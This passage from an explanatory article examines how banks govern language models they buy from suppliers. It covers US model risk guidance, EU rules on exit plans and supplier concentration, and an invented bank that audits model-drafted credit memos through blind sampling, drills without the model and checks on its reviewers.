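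The account of how examiners treated the 2011 guidance comes from the law firm Davis Polk, which also says that many considered it too prescriptive. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The regulators left out generative AI because it is new and changing quickly, and told banks to use their general risk management to decide how to control it. An article in American Banker objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The OCC announced that the regulators would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, but in July the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

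The old guidance would not have fully covered a language model either, because it defined a model by its numerical output. But the Federal Reserve and OCC added that banks should also apply a rigorous control process to methods that are more qualitative. Other US guidance partly fills the gap on suppliers. It advises banks to involve staff with the necessary knowledge at every stage of a supplier relationship, according to a copy reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet.

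### Exit plans and concentration in Europe

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to plan for the loss of a supplier. The Act covers technology services from outside suppliers, including language models that a bank uses over the internet. Its strictest duties apply when a service supports a "critical or important" function, one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law.

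For such services, Article 28 requires the firm to document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it regularly. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory obligations or giving customers a worse service. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

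Article 29 deals with concentration. Before signing a contract, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on the same supplier, or a closely connected one, for other important services. It must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers. It must also consider subcontractors, such as the developer of the language model behind a supplier's product.

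A single bank cannot see how many others have chosen the same supplier, so the Act also lets European regulators designate suppliers as critical to the financial system and oversee them directly. They designated the first 19 in November 2025. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops language models.

In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024), the FSB named dependence on a few suppliers as one of the main ways AI could threaten financial stability, along with firms behaving alike because they use similar models and data. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025), it found that a few companies dominate parts of the supply chain for generative AI, including specialised chips, cloud computing and the models themselves.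 A disruption at one of these companies could affect many financial firms at once if those firms had no ready substitute.

The FSB also found that most authorities were only beginning to monitor this. They lacked common definitions and data on which firms used which AI services for important work. Its warning therefore rests more on the structure of the market than on evidence of failures in banks. However, reliance on rating agencies had already shown that dependence on a few sources can go unmeasured until those sources all make the same mistake.

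### A bank that uses a language model for credit memos

In an invented example, a European bank considers 2,000 loan applications a year from manufacturers. Each application needs a credit memo, which describes the borrower, sets out the risks, grades the loan and recommends a decision. Sixteen analysts used to write the memos, and each memo took one analyst two days. A language model now drafts each memo from the borrower's accounts and letters, and six analysts review the drafts.

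The garden furniture maker applies for €2 million to build a warehouse. The draft reads well and its figures match the accounts. But it doesn't mention that the firm buys its steel tube from a single supplier that appears to be short of cash, because the only evidence is in a letter near the end of the file. A reviewer who checks the draft against the accounts won't notice the omission.

The six reviewers use the model themselves and have a queue to clear, so the bank also needs people outside the lending department to challenge the model. It chooses two people who have written many memos by hand, had no part in buying the model and do not earn more when the bank lends more. They report to the chief risk officer and can stop the bank from using the model for a type of loan. For some high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act similarly requires overseers who are competent and have authority, but the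 bank would need such people to protect itself anyway.

Every year the challengers pick 40 memos at random, have analysts write them from the original files without seeing the model's drafts, and compare the two versions. If the model omits something important in 5% of cases, the sample has about an 87% chance of containing at least one such case, by the same formula as for comprehension audits. The chance of finding an omission is somewhat lower, because the analysts will miss some things too. The work takes 80 days, 2% of the time the bank once spent on memos.

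The challengers can also run files through another developer's model and have somebody read each file where the two drafts disagree. Agreement is less informative, and the Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a close match with a benchmark can create false comfort.

Comparing memos with how the loans perform is the best test in principle, but a loan may take years to fail. Until then, the bank can watch for late payments and broken loan conditions. It should also record each time an analyst overrules the draft and whether the analyst was right. If analysts are often right to overrule the drafts, the model needs to be improved.

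**How the bank practises working without the model.** Once a year the bank switches the model off for a week. Six analysts who each take two days to write a memo can finish 15, so 25 of the week's 40 applications have to wait. The bank needs a rule for which to handle first, such as those from customers who would otherwise run out of cash. If the analysts now take three days over each memo, they finish only ten, and the bank learns that they have become slower at working unaided.

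In another week, the bank gives live applications to its reserve supplier. This shows whether the bank has copies of its instructions, past memos and corrections outside the first supplier's system. The bank should also check that the reserve does not use the same underlying model or depend on the same cloud company as the first supplier. The US military gave itself six months to remove Claude, but a bank whose supplier goes bankrupt may get no notice.

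A year of reports without a serious finding could mean that the model is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking its work. To find out whether their challenge is only formal, the bank can plant omissions in some drafts and count how many the reviewers find, making sure that nobody bases a decision on the altered versions. It can also ask a reviewer to explain, without opening the memo, the main risk of a loan approved last week.

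The direction of the objections also matters because, as the Federal Reserve and OCC observed, people who use models are less likely to dispute a result that suits them. If 48 of the last 50 objections turned a refusal into an approval, the lending staff are probably objecting to meet their targets, and nobody is looking for loans that the model was wrong to recommend. If the challengers have found real problems for two years and the bank has never restricted or changed the model, they have no influence, which is the clearest sign that the challenge isn't working.

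### Can small firms afford their own expertise?

Small firms would face the same strain with AI that the FSB found in 2014, because the number of memos a bank has to test does not shrink in proportion to its business. A bank that considers 100 applications a year would need about 33 blind memos to have the same 87% chance of including a serious omission. Writing them would take a third of the work the model was supposed to save, compared with 2% at the larger bank.

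One answer is that a small firm needs only enough expertise to check its supplier, not to replace it. The 2011 guidance let smaller banks use bought models without employing people who could build them, as long as the models suited their business. The European Act also scales its duties to a firm's size and risk. This approach lowers the cost but does not solve the sampling problem.

Small banks can also share the work. If ten banks with 100 applications each use the same model in the same way, they need only about 40 blind memos between them, or four each. ProSight's *Mind the Model Gaps* describes a consortium that has drafted contract clauses to help banks get enough information from software suppliers to validate their models. But Trevor Woolley, who manages model risk at Berkshire Bank, told ProSight that a bank cannot leave the risks to the supplier. A shared check can miss the same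 problem at every bank, so each bank would still need to examine the cases in which its borrowers are unusual.

A bank that cannot afford even this can limit what it hands over. It might let the model summarise accounts, because an analyst can check the summaries quickly, but not grade loans. US regulators aimed the 2026 guidance mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, which spares most small banks the cost of formal compliance, but those banks still bear the losses if the model is wrong.

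### What if the outside source knows better?

A bank's own judgement may be worse than its supplier's. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch employed many analysts and assembled CDOs themselves, yet they lost billions of dollars on top-rated slices they had kept. A bank may also want to grade its own loans favourably, because a better grade can reduce the capital it needs. The FSB told supervisors to guard against inflated internal ratings, and noted that the Basel Committee had found significant differences in the capital banks calculated, not all of which reflected differences in risk. The study of job tests found that overruling a better source can backfire in hiring too.

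This is a good reason not to let an analyst overrule the model whenever they disagree, but a weaker reason to stop doing analysis, because a less accurate checker can still be useful. Suppose the model misses 5% of serious risks and an analyst working alone misses 15%. If the analyst works without seeing the draft and the two make unrelated mistakes, only 0.75% of serious risks get past both.

The bank can therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to look again. Some central banks already respond to a rating downgrade by making a fuller assessment of their own instead of selling automatically. At the invented bank, if an analyst worried about the steel supplier, someone would ask the furniture maker where else it could buy tube, rather than cancel the warehouse loan.
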